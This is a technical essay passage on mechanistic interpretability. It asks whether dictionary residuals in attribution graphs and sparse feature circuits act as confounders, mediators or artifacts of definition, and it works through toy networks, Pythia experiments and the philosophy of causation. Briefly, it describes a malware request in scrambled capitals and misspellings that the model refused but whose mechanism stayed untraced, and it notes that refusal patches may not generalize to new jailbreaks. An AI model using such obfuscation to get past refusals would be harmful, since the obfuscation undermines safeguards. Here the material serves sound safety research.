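**Regression weights as measures of influence.** In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that ranked first on their statistical measure hardly changed this probability, while zeroing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, but those results show the same problem. Among ablations that had any effect, regression predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, while gradients did so in 91 to 97 percent. Some of the regression's errors occurred because it used only the final token position, where many of the features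 were never active. For those features it predicted no change, which counted as an error.

When c = −1, a and y1 are independent only because two routes from u cancel, so a researcher who assigned them to separate mechanisms because they were uncorrelated would be wrong. On the input u = 2, v = 1, setting a to 0 lowers y1 from 1 to −1. Partial cancellation can mislead in a similar way. When c = −0.9, the correlation between a and y1 is only 0.1, although the effect of patching a is unchanged.

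Measuring effects by patching avoids these problems. A patch sets a without changing u or r, so it moves y1 by 1 and leaves y2 unchanged, whatever the value of c or the correlation between u and v. Direct connections calculated from the weights, such as those between transcoder features, also avoid these problems because they do not depend on which features tend to occur together.

Patching can still give results that do not generalize. Joshi and colleagues point out that making a model refuse a request by patching an activation supports a claim about the conditions tested, but not that the same patch will work on new kinds of jailbreak. The size of the patch also matters. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effects of small changes to a feature almost exactly, but when the change was five times the feature's largest observed value, the predictions for most features were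 off by more than half of the actual effect.

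## Is the residual an omitted mediator?

In the example network with c = 0.5, the input u reaches y1 by two routes, u → a → y1 and u → r → y1, so the residual r mediates part of the effect of u. It mediates none of the effect of a, because patching a leaves r unchanged. In a deep network, however, a feature's effect on the output passes through every later layer, and each of those layers has its own residual. A residual can therefore mediate the effects of the input and of earlier features, as well as confound the features that come after it.

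### Total, direct and path-specific effects

The total effect of one variable on another is the change in the second when we change the first and let everything else respond. With v = 1, raising u from 1 to 2 raises y1 from 2.5 to 4, so the total effect is 1.5. The direct effect is the change that remains when we hold the mediators at their original values. If we hold a and r fixed, y1 stays at 2.5, so u has no direct effect on it.

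A path-specific effect is the change in the output when only one path carries the new value. To find the effect through r, we take r from the run with u = 2 and a from the run with u = 1. This gives y1 = 1 + 2 = 3, an increase of 0.5. The reverse gives y1 = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the effect through a is 1.

These two effects add up to the total because the network is linear. Suppose layer 2 also had a feature equal to a × r. Raising u from 1 to 2 would raise that feature from 1.5 to 4, a total effect of 2.5. The effect through a alone would be 1.5, and the effect through r alone would be 0.5. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both a and r change, so it can't be attributed to either path alone.

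If we leave out r and redraw the arrows by latent projection, the graph gains an arrow from u to y1 with a weight of 0.5. The total effect is still correct, but the 0.5 that passed through r now looks direct. Holding r at its old value blocks this part of the effect, but a reader of the new graph might conclude that no patch at layer 1 could.

Another option is to keep r as an error node and draw no arrows into it. The only route from u to y1 is then through a, and there is no route from u to y2. The table shows the effects of raising u by 1 in each graph.

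| Graph | On y1 through a | On y1 by another route | Total on y1 | Total on y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 1 | 0.5, through r | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| r left out, arrows redrawn | 1 | 0.5, labeled direct | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| r as an error node without inputs | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

A graph that omits r and includes only the connections the weights specify among u and the features has the same totals as the last row.

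### Attribution graphs

The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs have no inputs. Their dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activation at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They call the model a replacement model when these reconstructions are substituted for the real MLP outputs. Errors accumulate in the replacement model because a wrong output at one layer changes the input to the next. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only 50 percent of test prompts. The original completed all the test prompts correctly, but with less than 80 percent confidence.

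To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (which determine how much each token position takes from the others) and the denominators that it uses to normalize activations.
2. They replace each MLP sublayer with the transcoder's reconstruction, and hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.
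3. At each layer and position, they add the transcoder's residual as a constant.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. It is also linear except for the last step in the encoder, which converts each feature's score into a coefficient that is usually zero.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

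A(s → t) = f_s · w(s → t),

where f_s is the coefficient of s, and w(s → t) is the amount that one unit of s adds to the encoder score of t. The calculation of w adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through attention and through the connections that carry activations forward. For an error node, the same calculation uses the residual vector in place of the feature's coefficient and direction. Apart from a constant, the edges into a feature add up to its encoder score.

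In the example network on the input u = v = 1, the edges into y1 would be 1 from a and 1.5 from the error node. Their sum, 2.5, is correct. But the graph doesn't show that 0.5 of the error node's contribution came from u and 1 came from v. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere."

### How much influence comes from error nodes

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a dictionary with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 percent. These figures are averages over layers and do not measure how much of the influence on each model's final output comes from residuals.

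Ameisen and colleagues measure that with two scores. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all paths between them. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. In the example network on u = v = 1, y1 receives 0.4 of its influence through a and 0.6 from the error node, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct inputs that come from features or tokens, averaged over nodes with more weight on the influential ones.

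They compared the cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features, using the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement scores are far apart, probably because paths are longer with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. A modest residual at each layer can leave most of a long computation untraced. If every step lost 20 percent of the influence to error nodes, 64 percent would remain after two steps and 41 percent after four.

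Neither score measures how much of a particular token's effect is missing. In the example network, u accounts for 0.4 of the influence on y1 if the error node has no inputs. If we trace the error node back to u and v, u's share rises to 0.6. The untraced influence behind a low replacement score may therefore come from the same tokens as the traced influence, or from entirely different ones.

On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes at the positions of the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were visible at the start of the model's reply, but nobody could trace them back to the words that had triggered them. The large residual is unsurprising because the prompt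 was unlike the dictionary's training text, but such unusual prompts are among those that safety researchers most want to understand.

### Tests by perturbation

An attribution graph also predicts what will happen when a feature changes. Ameisen and colleagues set each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts to zero and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

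A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement declined with every further layer, and the changes diverged much more in size than in direction.

Holding the residuals constant causes some of this disagreement, because the original model's residuals respond to a perturbation, but it is probably not the main cause. Larger dictionaries leave smaller residuals, yet they agreed with the original model slightly less on direction and clearly less on size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come mostly from the normalization denominators, which they also held constant. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so these cannot explain the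 disagreement.

They also point out that some successful interventions are weak evidence. When attention is frozen, changing a feature almost automatically has the effect that a direct edge implies, because the edge and the intervention use the same weights. A stronger test is a chain in which one feature raises a second, which raises a third. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that interventions on features capture only part of the mechanism. A parallel route through the residuals could explain this.

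### Error nodes with inputs

Marks and colleagues also include residuals as nodes, but in their sparse feature circuits the residuals have incoming as well as outgoing edges. During the forward pass, they rewrite each activation as Df + b + r, so the coefficients and the residual both become steps in the computation. They then score every node by how much patching it changes a metric, such as the preference for "are" over "is".

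The score of an edge is a path-specific effect. For an edge from s to t, they give t the value it would have if s were patched, leave everything else that s directly affects unchanged, and measure the change in the metric m. If s also reaches t through intermediate nodes, they subtract those routes. Running the model separately for every edge would take too long, so they use the approximation

(∂m/∂t) · (∂t/∂s) · (s_patched − s_original).

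This also works when t is a residual. The only difference is that t is then a vector, and Marks and colleagues found a way to calculate the product without a separate pass for each coordinate. In the example network, their method would correctly assign 0.5 to the route u → r → y1.

To interpret the node scores, we need to know that the calculation holds the residual constant when it varies a feature at the same site. If the residual were instead recalculated as the original activation minus the new reconstruction, it would change by the opposite amount and cancel the change in the feature.

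To test a circuit C, they hold every node outside it at its average value and calculate its faithfulness,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is a circuit with no nodes. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's average performance. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favors features somewhat, because a single error node is a whole vector.

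They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residuals of MLP and attention outputs did moderate damage. Removing the residuals of the activations themselves severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any circuit could reach. This difference makes sense if the residuals are mediators, because the activation carries everything that earlier layers have computed, while the output of one sublayer only adds to it. In the example network, holding r at its average of 0 removes a third of u's effect on y1 and all of u's effect on y2.

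Giving error nodes inputs preserves the size of an effect and shows where the effect came from. It doesn't explain what the residual represents, so a path through an error node still has a step that nobody can interpret.

### Features that the graph leaves out

Some mediators are missing from a graph even though the dictionary contains them. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. Its local replacement model, like those for language models, holds attention patterns, normalization denominators and transcoder residuals constant. A graph for one feature in the image part of the model typically has about 10,000 nodes, and finding each node's inputs requires a separate backward pass. *DifFRACT* therefore limits each graph to 1,000 passes, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU, and uses them on the features that seem most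 influential.

The graph then contains features whose inputs nobody has calculated. Mazur and colleagues combine these features' contributions into truncation-error nodes, which they keep separate from the reconstruction-error nodes. In the example network with u = v = 1, a graph of y1 that stopped before tracing a would have a truncation error of 1 and a reconstruction error of 1.5.

The distinction is useful because more computing time reduces truncation error, while reducing reconstruction error requires a better dictionary. If a graph shows only the sum of the two errors, a reader cannot tell which remedy would help. Pruning a graph for readability has a similar effect to truncation. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym prompt from 236 nodes to 55, the completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70, because they count pruned nodes as errors. The dictionary's reconstruction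 was equally good in both graphs.

### How residuals respond to interventions

If a residual is a mediator, it should change when an earlier feature changes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this change in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The experiments used 14 pairs of sparse autoencoders, six public and eight trained by Li. Each pair had one autoencoder for the activation at some layer and one for the activation at the next. At each of 512 positions in ordinary text, Li multiplied the coefficient of each active feature in the earlier layer by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, ran the model's next layer, and encoded the result with the pair's second autoencoder.

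Five of the public pairs and all of Li's own use a TopK rule, in which the encoder keeps the k highest positive scores as coefficients (16 of 32,768 in the public dictionaries for Pythia-70M) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in scores can therefore push one feature out of the top k and bring another in. In the public TopK pairs, setting one earlier feature to zero changed which later features were active in 74 to 89 percent of cases.

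Attribution graphs usually leave out these replacements. They use derivatives to predict how scores will change, but only for features that were already active. Li proposes a "margin graph", which uses the same derivatives to predict every feature's score and then picks the top k again. Li measured each prediction's error relative to the true change in coefficients, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. When Li set one feature to zero in the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, the median error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph.

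#### Changes that cancel

The change in an activation is the decoded change in its features plus the change in its residual. In the public TopK pairs, the decoded change from features that entered or left the top k was, at the median, 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation. When Li included the features that stayed active, the ratio was 1.41 to 1.82. The decoded change was thus larger than the change in the activation, and an opposing change in the residual canceled the excess.

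This happens because a feature enters or leaves with a coefficient near the cutoff, however small the intervention. Suppose the cutoff is 1 and one feature replaces another whose direction is perpendicular to its own. The decoded change is then about √2, or 1.41, long. If the activation moves by only 0.1, the residual must move by at least 1.31. Li proves more generally that when one feature replaces another, the decoded change is at least the cutoff times the distance between their directions, minus a term proportional to the largest change in any score.

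The remaining public pair used a ReLU rule, which keeps every positive score, so coefficients rise smoothly from zero. Features that became active or inactive contributed only 0.045 times the change in the activation, but the residual still responded substantially. The whole decoded change had a median length 0.64 times that of the activation change, and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.60. Combining these medians gives a rough estimate that the squared length of the residual's change was 64 percent of the squared length of the activation's change, although the later dictionary left only 22 percent of the variance unexplained. This suggests that a residual's share of variance can be much smaller than its share of the response to an intervention.

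#### Predictions across two layers

Li then predicted how an intervention at layer 3 of Pythia-70M would affect the features at layer 5. Some predictions used only the change in layer 4's features, omitting the change in its residual, while others used the full activation. The table shows the median error in the layer-5 coefficients.

| Change passed on from layer 4 | Error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
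| Features, as predicted by the standard graph | 0.884 |
| Features, as predicted by the margin graph | 0.999 |
| Features, exact values | 0.996 |
| Full activation, as predicted from derivatives | 0.053 |
| Full activation, exact values | 0.029 |

Even with the exact changes in the layer-4 features, the error in predicting layer 5 was close to that of predicting no change. Keeping the full activation reduced the error to 0.053, so the derivatives were accurate enough, and the first prediction failed because it omitted the change in the residual.

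#### Predicting the model's output

Li also tested predictions of the model's output on prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", measuring the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Li intervened on each layer 3 feature that was active at the last position of 200 prompts, and kept the 4,893 interventions that changed this difference by at least 0.034. For each one, Li inserted the predicted coefficients at layer 4, left that layer's residual at its old value, and ran the rest of the model.

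The standard graph's coefficients had a mean error of 0.146, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. The margin graph's more accurate coefficients did worse, with an error of 0.285, and even the exact coefficients had an error of 0.269. When Li inserted the exact coefficients and the new residual together, the patch reproduced the intervention's effect, as it must.

The standard graph did best because it omits both the replacement of some features by others and the opposing movement of the residual, which largely cancel. The margin graph includes only the replacement. Modeling the features more accurately can therefore make the model of the network less accurate if the residual stays fixed. The margin graph did not meet the criteria Li had set in advance for its success on this test. The test covered only one task and one pair of dictionaries.

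The two-layer failure is probably less severe in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. Li's predictions replaced the whole activation change with its decoded features at layer 4. In a transcoder graph, an earlier feature's contribution can bypass the intermediate MLP sublayers through skip connections, so holding the residuals constant omits only the part of each sublayer's response that the transcoder fails to reproduce. This fits the gradual loss of agreement in Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests, although no experiment described here compares the two kinds of graph directly.

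### Which conclusions depend on the missing route

An edge between two features shows only that no other feature in the graph lies between them. The effect may still be indirect in the original network, with mediators missing from the graph because of the residuals or the dictionary's design. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph lacks. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. The shorter paths improve the replacement score but may hide some mediators.

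Shares of influence by path are also unreliable, and the missing part can have either sign. At c = −1, the two routes from u to y1 cancel, but a graph in which r has no inputs still gives u an effect of 1 on y1. Researchers therefore cannot correct the shares by scaling up the visible paths to account for the error nodes.

Showing that a circuit is complete takes more than edges that add up correctly. The edges in an attribution graph always add up, however poor the dictionary, because the error nodes make up for whatever the features miss. Marks and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. They eliminated Pythia-70M's performance on the agreement tasks by removing only a few features, with every residual left in place. The residuals alone were therefore not enough to do the task, but they may still have been necessary. If an output is the product of a feature and a residual, for example,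 removing either one eliminates it.

Omitting the residual causes the largest errors in predictions over several layers, because the omission can recur at each layer. Suppose again that a third layer of the example network has a feature z = y1 + r. Raising u by 1 raises y1 by 1.5 and z by 2. If r is held constant, the predicted increase is 1 for both, so the prediction misses a third of the effect on y1 and half of the effect on z.

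Total effects measured by running the model do not have this problem. If we patch a feature in a language model and recompute everything after it, the later residuals respond as they normally would. But some published interventions do not recompute everything. To test particular edges, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed and hold MLP outputs at preset values over a chosen range of layers. They therefore measure the effect along the remaining routes, which can differ from the total effect.

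## Is the residual neither, because it is part of how the features are defined?

A hidden common cause and a mediator are both parts of the system under study, but the residual may not be. A language model computes activations but never computes a feature's coefficient or a residual. Researchers calculate these from the activations, using a dictionary they trained separately. The residual may therefore play no causal role and exist only because a particular dictionary describes the activation incompletely.

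### Two drawings of one computation

There are two ways to draw the example network. In the literal drawing, u and v determine layer 1, and layer 1 determines y1 and y2. The feature a and the residual r only describe layer 1, so each has an arrow from layer 1 and no arrows leading out. The residual therefore has no effects, and the common cause of y1 and y2 is layer 1 as a whole.

In the rewritten diagram, a and r replace layer 1, and both have arrows into layer 2. Marks and colleagues use this kind of diagram when they split each activation into features and a residual.

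The justification for the rewritten drawing is that x = Df + b + r holds exactly on every input, so replacing x with the sum does not change the network's outputs. But the equation does not determine what happens when someone changes a feature, because either x or r could change with it. The rewritten drawing assumes r stays the same, since a change in r could cancel the change in the feature.

No experiment on the network can show which drawing is right. Both give the same outputs on every input, and both give the same results for patches if we describe the patches in the same terms. For example, when u = v = 1, raising a by 1 in the rewritten drawing is the same operation as moving layer 1 from (1, 1.5) to (2, 1.5) in the literal one.

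It would be a mistake to conclude from the literal drawing that features have no effects either. The reasoning resembles an old argument about the mind. If mental states differ from brain states but cannot change unless brain states do, and the brain state is enough to produce an action, then the mental state seems to contribute nothing. Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. The same reply works for features. An activation determines its features, so nobody can change a feature while holding the activation fixed, and it is unreasonable to require this before accepting that a feature has effects. The temperature of a gas would not meet this requirement either, because it cannot change while every molecule keeps its speed.

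So the choice between the drawings depends partly on their purpose. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, reach a similar view about a rule that excludes unnecessary arrows from causal graphs. They show that the rule can fail when some variables are exact functions of others, and argue that we should judge a method for finding causal graphs partly by how people will use the graphs to reason about interventions. The rewritten drawing suits a researcher who wants to predict the effect of adding a feature's direction to an activation, while the literal drawing better describes what the network itself contains.

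### The same feature with a different direction

Adding a direction to a dictionary changes the residual but not the network. If we add (0, 1) to the example network's dictionary and use the second coordinate of layer 1 as its coefficient, the residual becomes zero on every input. The old residual is now a feature, and y1 and y2 are unchanged. Redefining a variable would not remove a real hidden cause, such as the gas level in the grill.

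This argument is weaker than it seems, because the error variables in an ordinary causal model also depend on which variables the model includes. An economist who adds a measured cause to a model changes the error variable without changing the economy, and nobody concludes from this that the excluded causes were unreal.

Changing the direction of an existing feature causes a more serious problem. Suppose the coefficient of a is still the first coordinate of layer 1, so a = u on every input, but its direction is (1, k) instead of (1, 0). The reconstruction is then (u, ku) and the residual is (0, (0.5 − k)u + v). The table shows the effects of raising a by 1 with the residual held fixed.

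| Direction of a | Residual on u = v = 1 | Effect on y1 | Effect on y2 | Slope of y2 on a, minus the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

All three rows have the same network and, on each input, the same coefficient. Yet the effect of a on y2 ranges from 0 to 1, and the bias in the regression slope can be positive, zero or negative. Whether the residual confounds the effect of a therefore depends on the direction the dictionary assigns to a, as well as on the network and its inputs.

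The direction also determines whether a causal discovery algorithm gives the right answer. When c = 0, a and y2 are independent, and FCI concludes that a does not affect y2. This is true if a has the direction (1, 0), but false if it has the direction (1, 0.5), because raising a by 1 then raises y2 by 0.5. The data are identical in both cases. With the second direction, the residual v − 0.5u exactly cancels a's effect in the unpatched network, which violates faithfulness.

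### Ambiguous manipulations

Medicine has a similar problem with variables that combine several quantities. In an example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, total cholesterol combines LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of the two is high. When a treatment produces a medium level, the risk of heart disease is 80 percent if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 10 percent if LDL is low and HDL is high.

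Their figures imply a risk of about 48 percent in the whole population, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly increase or reduce the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomized trial would show the effect of whichever treatment the doctors happened to use, but not that another treatment could have had the opposite effect.

"Set a to 2" is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify the second coordinate of layer 1. On u = v = 1, y1 is 3.5 if we move layer 1 along (1, 0) and 4 if we move it along (1, 0.5). If we also remove the residual, so that layer 1 becomes (2, 0), y1 is 2. The encoder outputs a = 2 in all three cases.

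An interpretability researcher is better placed than a doctor who has never heard of HDL, because the researcher knows exactly which vector the patch adds. The experiment is precise, but the researcher makes the report ambiguous by calling the result the effect of the feature without giving the direction or explaining what happened to the residual.

#### When the ambiguity is harmless

In a second version of the cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. A medium level then gives a risk of 30 percent, no matter how the treatment produces that level. Manipulating total cholesterol still has an ambiguous effect on another disease that HDL alone causes, so a variable can have a well-defined effect on one outcome and not on another.

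In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward makes this a general requirement. A higher-level variable counts as a cause of an outcome only if setting it to a given value has the same or nearly the same effect however the lower-level variables realize that value. The temperature of a gas meets this requirement for pressure, because many different arrangements of molecules with the same temperature produce almost the same pressure.

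A feature's coefficient would meet Woodward's requirement if later layers responded to nothing else in the activation. In practice they also respond to the residual and to other features. Defenders of feature graphs can answer that the coefficient has a uniform effect once we hold the rest fixed, as we would for any other cause. But this answer treats the residual as a separate variable rather than as part of how the activation realizes the coefficient. Since that is the point in dispute, the requirement clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

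Dong adds in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention can be well defined for a total effect but not for a direct effect. One example is the effect of sex on a student's choice of college major. The total effect may be clear, but the direct effect requires holding social biases about sex fixed, and all the available data come from a society with such biases. In a network, the total effect of adding a stated vector to an activation is always well defined, but the effect of one feature with every other feature held fixed may not be.

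Ambiguity also limits what researchers can learn from observations. Spirtes and Scheines consider data on total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. If every manipulation is unambiguous, the data show that changing total cholesterol has no effect on either of the other diseases. If manipulations may be ambiguous, the answer for both is "can't tell", because a drug could change total cholesterol by changing HDL or LDL. Casini, Moneta and Capasso show in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2021) that badly defined variables can also lead standard search methods to false conclusions. They propose looking for such variables by representing the data in terms of statistically independent components.

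### Can we set features and residuals independently?

The philosopher James Woodward has also proposed a condition for a whole set of variables, called independent fixability. According to *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024), a set satisfies this condition if and only if possible interventions can bring about any combination of the variables' values. Gebharter and Sekatskaya expect non-causal relations to violate it regularly. It should hold when the variables describe distinct events, which do not overlap in space and time.

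A graph that contains layer 1, a and r violates the condition. Nobody can set layer 1 to (1, 1.5) and a to 2 at the same time, because a is the first coordinate of layer 1. The rewritten drawing avoids this violation by leaving layer 1 out. It has no other problem in the example network, because layer 1 is the pair (a, r) and every pair is possible.

The public dictionaries for Pythia-70M are larger, with 32,768 directions for an activation of 512 numbers. Those 512 numbers determine all 33,280 numbers in the coefficients and the residual, so most combinations of coefficients and residual do not describe any activation.

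Whether this matters depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* distinguishes "setting" interventions, which need only replace a variable's equation with a constant, from interventions that must also be possible in some meaningful sense. Its example is a variable with the values lizard, kitten and raven. We can change this variable in an equation, but we have no coherent idea of what it would mean to change a raven into a kitten.

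Patching a feature is less strange than that, because the patched activation is an ordinary vector that the network can process. But it may be impossible for this vector to have the coefficients and residual the researcher intended.

#### A patch that reads back differently

A dictionary with two directions is enough to show this. The directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and b = 0. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, keeps the larger one as that direction's coefficient and sets the other coefficient to zero.

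For the activation x = (1, 0.4), the scores are 1 and 0.92. The encoder selects the first direction with a coefficient of 1, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.4). If a researcher halves the coefficient and holds the residual fixed, the new activation is (0.5, 0.4) and its scores are 0.5 and 0.62, so the encoder selects the second direction.

| | Activation | Coefficient of (1, 0) | Coefficient of (0.6, 0.8) | Residual |
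|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | (1, 0.4) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0.4) |
| Values the researcher sets | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0.4) |
| Values the encoder reads back | (0.5, 0.4) | 0 | 0.62 | (0.128, −0.096) |

The last two rows describe the same vector, so the next layer responds identically, but the explanations differ. In the researcher's terms, one feature fell by half and everything else stayed the same. In the encoder's terms, one feature disappeared, another took its place, and the residual changed. The decoded features moved further than the activation did, and the residual canceled the excess, as in Li's measurements on Pythia.

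With the residual at (0, 0.4), the encoder selects the first direction only while its coefficient is above 0.8, so lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.9 works as intended. Setting it to zero still leaves a feature active, because the encoder then assigns the second direction a coefficient of 0.32. A coefficient of 0.5 on the first direction can occur only if the residual's second coordinate is at most 0.25. The dictionary's definitions exclude the other combinations of coefficient and residual, whatever network the activation comes from.

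Writing to a feature and reading from it can be even more completely separate. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained dictionaries on a toy model whose true features were known. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 directions that matched a true feature were never active when that feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded dictionary.

Some of these failures occur because the toy model stores two features in opposite directions along one line. The encoder keeps only positive scores, so a direction that detects one of these features cannot detect the other. Moving the activation backward along that direction can still steer the model toward the undetected feature. Bal found five pairs in which setting the coefficient to zero had no effect but steering along the direction worked well. These rates come from a very small model. In a test on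 GPT-2, only one of seven matched directions was inactive in this way.

### Causes and components

If features and residuals are parts of an activation, the arrows between them and the activation represent composition, not causation. Philosophers have debated whether causal discovery algorithms can handle both relations at once.

Gebharter (2017), in *Uncovering constitutive relevance relations in mechanisms*, proposes using the PC algorithm to find which parts of a system make up a larger phenomenon. On this proposal, composition behaves statistically like deterministic causation. Casini and Baumgartner (2023), in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, object that the exact relations between wholes and parts violate faithfulness too often for PC to be reliable.

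Their main example is an amplifier with two transistors. If the input is 2 volts and there is no noise, the first transistor adds 2 volts and the second adds 12, so the total gain is 14. Any two of these three gains determine the third, so conditional on those two, the third is constant and therefore independent of both the input and the distortion in the loudspeaker. PC so deletes every edge between the gains and the rest of the system, although the input affects the gains.

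Leaving out some of the parts would avoid the exact relation, but Casini and Baumgartner point out that parts often affect other variables as well, so a missing part is a missing common cause, and the remaining variables are not causally sufficient.

The same dilemma arises for feature graphs, because any two of the activation, the reconstruction and the residual determine the third, just as with the three gains. A graph with all three violates faithfulness, while one that keeps only the reconstruction omits whatever the residual contributes to several later features.

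Glymour, Ramsey and Wang (2023) dispute the general conclusion in *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*. They argue that composition is usually only "semi-deterministic". For instance, sulfuric acid always contains sulfur, but sulfur often occurs without sulfuric acid. Such relations leave enough variation for PC to work in most cases.

They also report a successful use of a modified PC algorithm to detect carbonate minerals from the light that rocks reflect. In a Mojave desert test, it agreed with experts about the presence of carbonates in 15 of 20 samples. However, the algorithm compared each rock's spectrum with the spectra of known minerals. It did not analyze a set of variables that contained both a whole and all of its parts.

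Glymour and colleagues concede, in the case of the amplifier, that adding a variable that is an exact function of the others can defeat PC. They advise against adding such a variable and recommend removing variables defined in terms of other measured variables.

The equation x = Df + b + r is the same kind of equation as the amplifier's, so the concession applies to it, rather than the argument about sulfuric acid. Their advice therefore allows the same two drawings as before. A researcher can keep the activation and treat the features and residual as descriptions of it, or keep the features and residual and drop the activation. The advice does not support keeping the features while dropping both the activation and the residual.

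Glymour and colleagues also object to how some examples divide the world into variables. Casini and Baumgartner describe a vote that counts if a person raises either the left hand or the right, but not both. Treating each hand as a separate variable produces misleading independences. Glymour and colleagues reply that "left" and "right" are better treated as two values of one variable, and that anyone can create such independences by splitting a variable into logically connected pieces. A dictionary splits an activation into thousands of connected pieces, so the natural remedy is to treat all of a layer's features and its residual as one variable. This restores the literal drawing, but the drawing no longer shows which feature had which effect.

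### Does patching the residual show that it is a cause?

The obvious objection is that a residual must be a cause if changing it changes the model's output. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted Pythia-70M when they removed the residuals from its activations.

Tests on GPT-2 small in 2024 seemed to strengthen this reply. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction, which removes the residual, changed the model's next-token probabilities more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The difference from the original probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. The gap remained when the change affected only one token position, so errors adding up across the text do not fully explain it. For the outputs of attention sublayers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

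These results show that residuals differ from random noise, but not that they are unusually important, because a random direction is a weak comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction lies mostly where they vary little. Later layers may hardly respond to changes there. A fairer comparison would use random changes that follow the same pattern of variation as the activations.

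Even a perfect comparison would not decide between the two drawings. In the literal drawing, removing the residual is a change from one activation to another. Suppose we change layer 1 of the example network from (1, 1.5) to (1, 0). With the original dictionary, this removes the residual. With a dictionary that also contains (0, 1), it sets a feature to zero. If a instead has the direction (1, 0.5), it changes the residual from 1 to −0.5. The operation and its result, y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, are the same in all three cases.

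The reply still shows that features and residuals must be treated alike. The evidence that features are causes also comes from patching, and it can be redescribed in the same way. Anyone who counts features as causes because patching them changes the output must therefore count the residual as one too. Denying that the residual is a cause because it exists only relative to a dictionary would rule out the features as well. The argument from definition is therefore a poor defense of a graph that includes features and omits residuals.

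### Features that differ between dictionaries

If different dictionaries kept finding the same features, there could still be more reason to count features than residuals as real parts of the network. Delisle and Tan tested whether they do by training several dictionaries for each model, varying only the dictionaries' random starting points. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to a direction in another dictionary was at least 0.7. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set the feature to zero.

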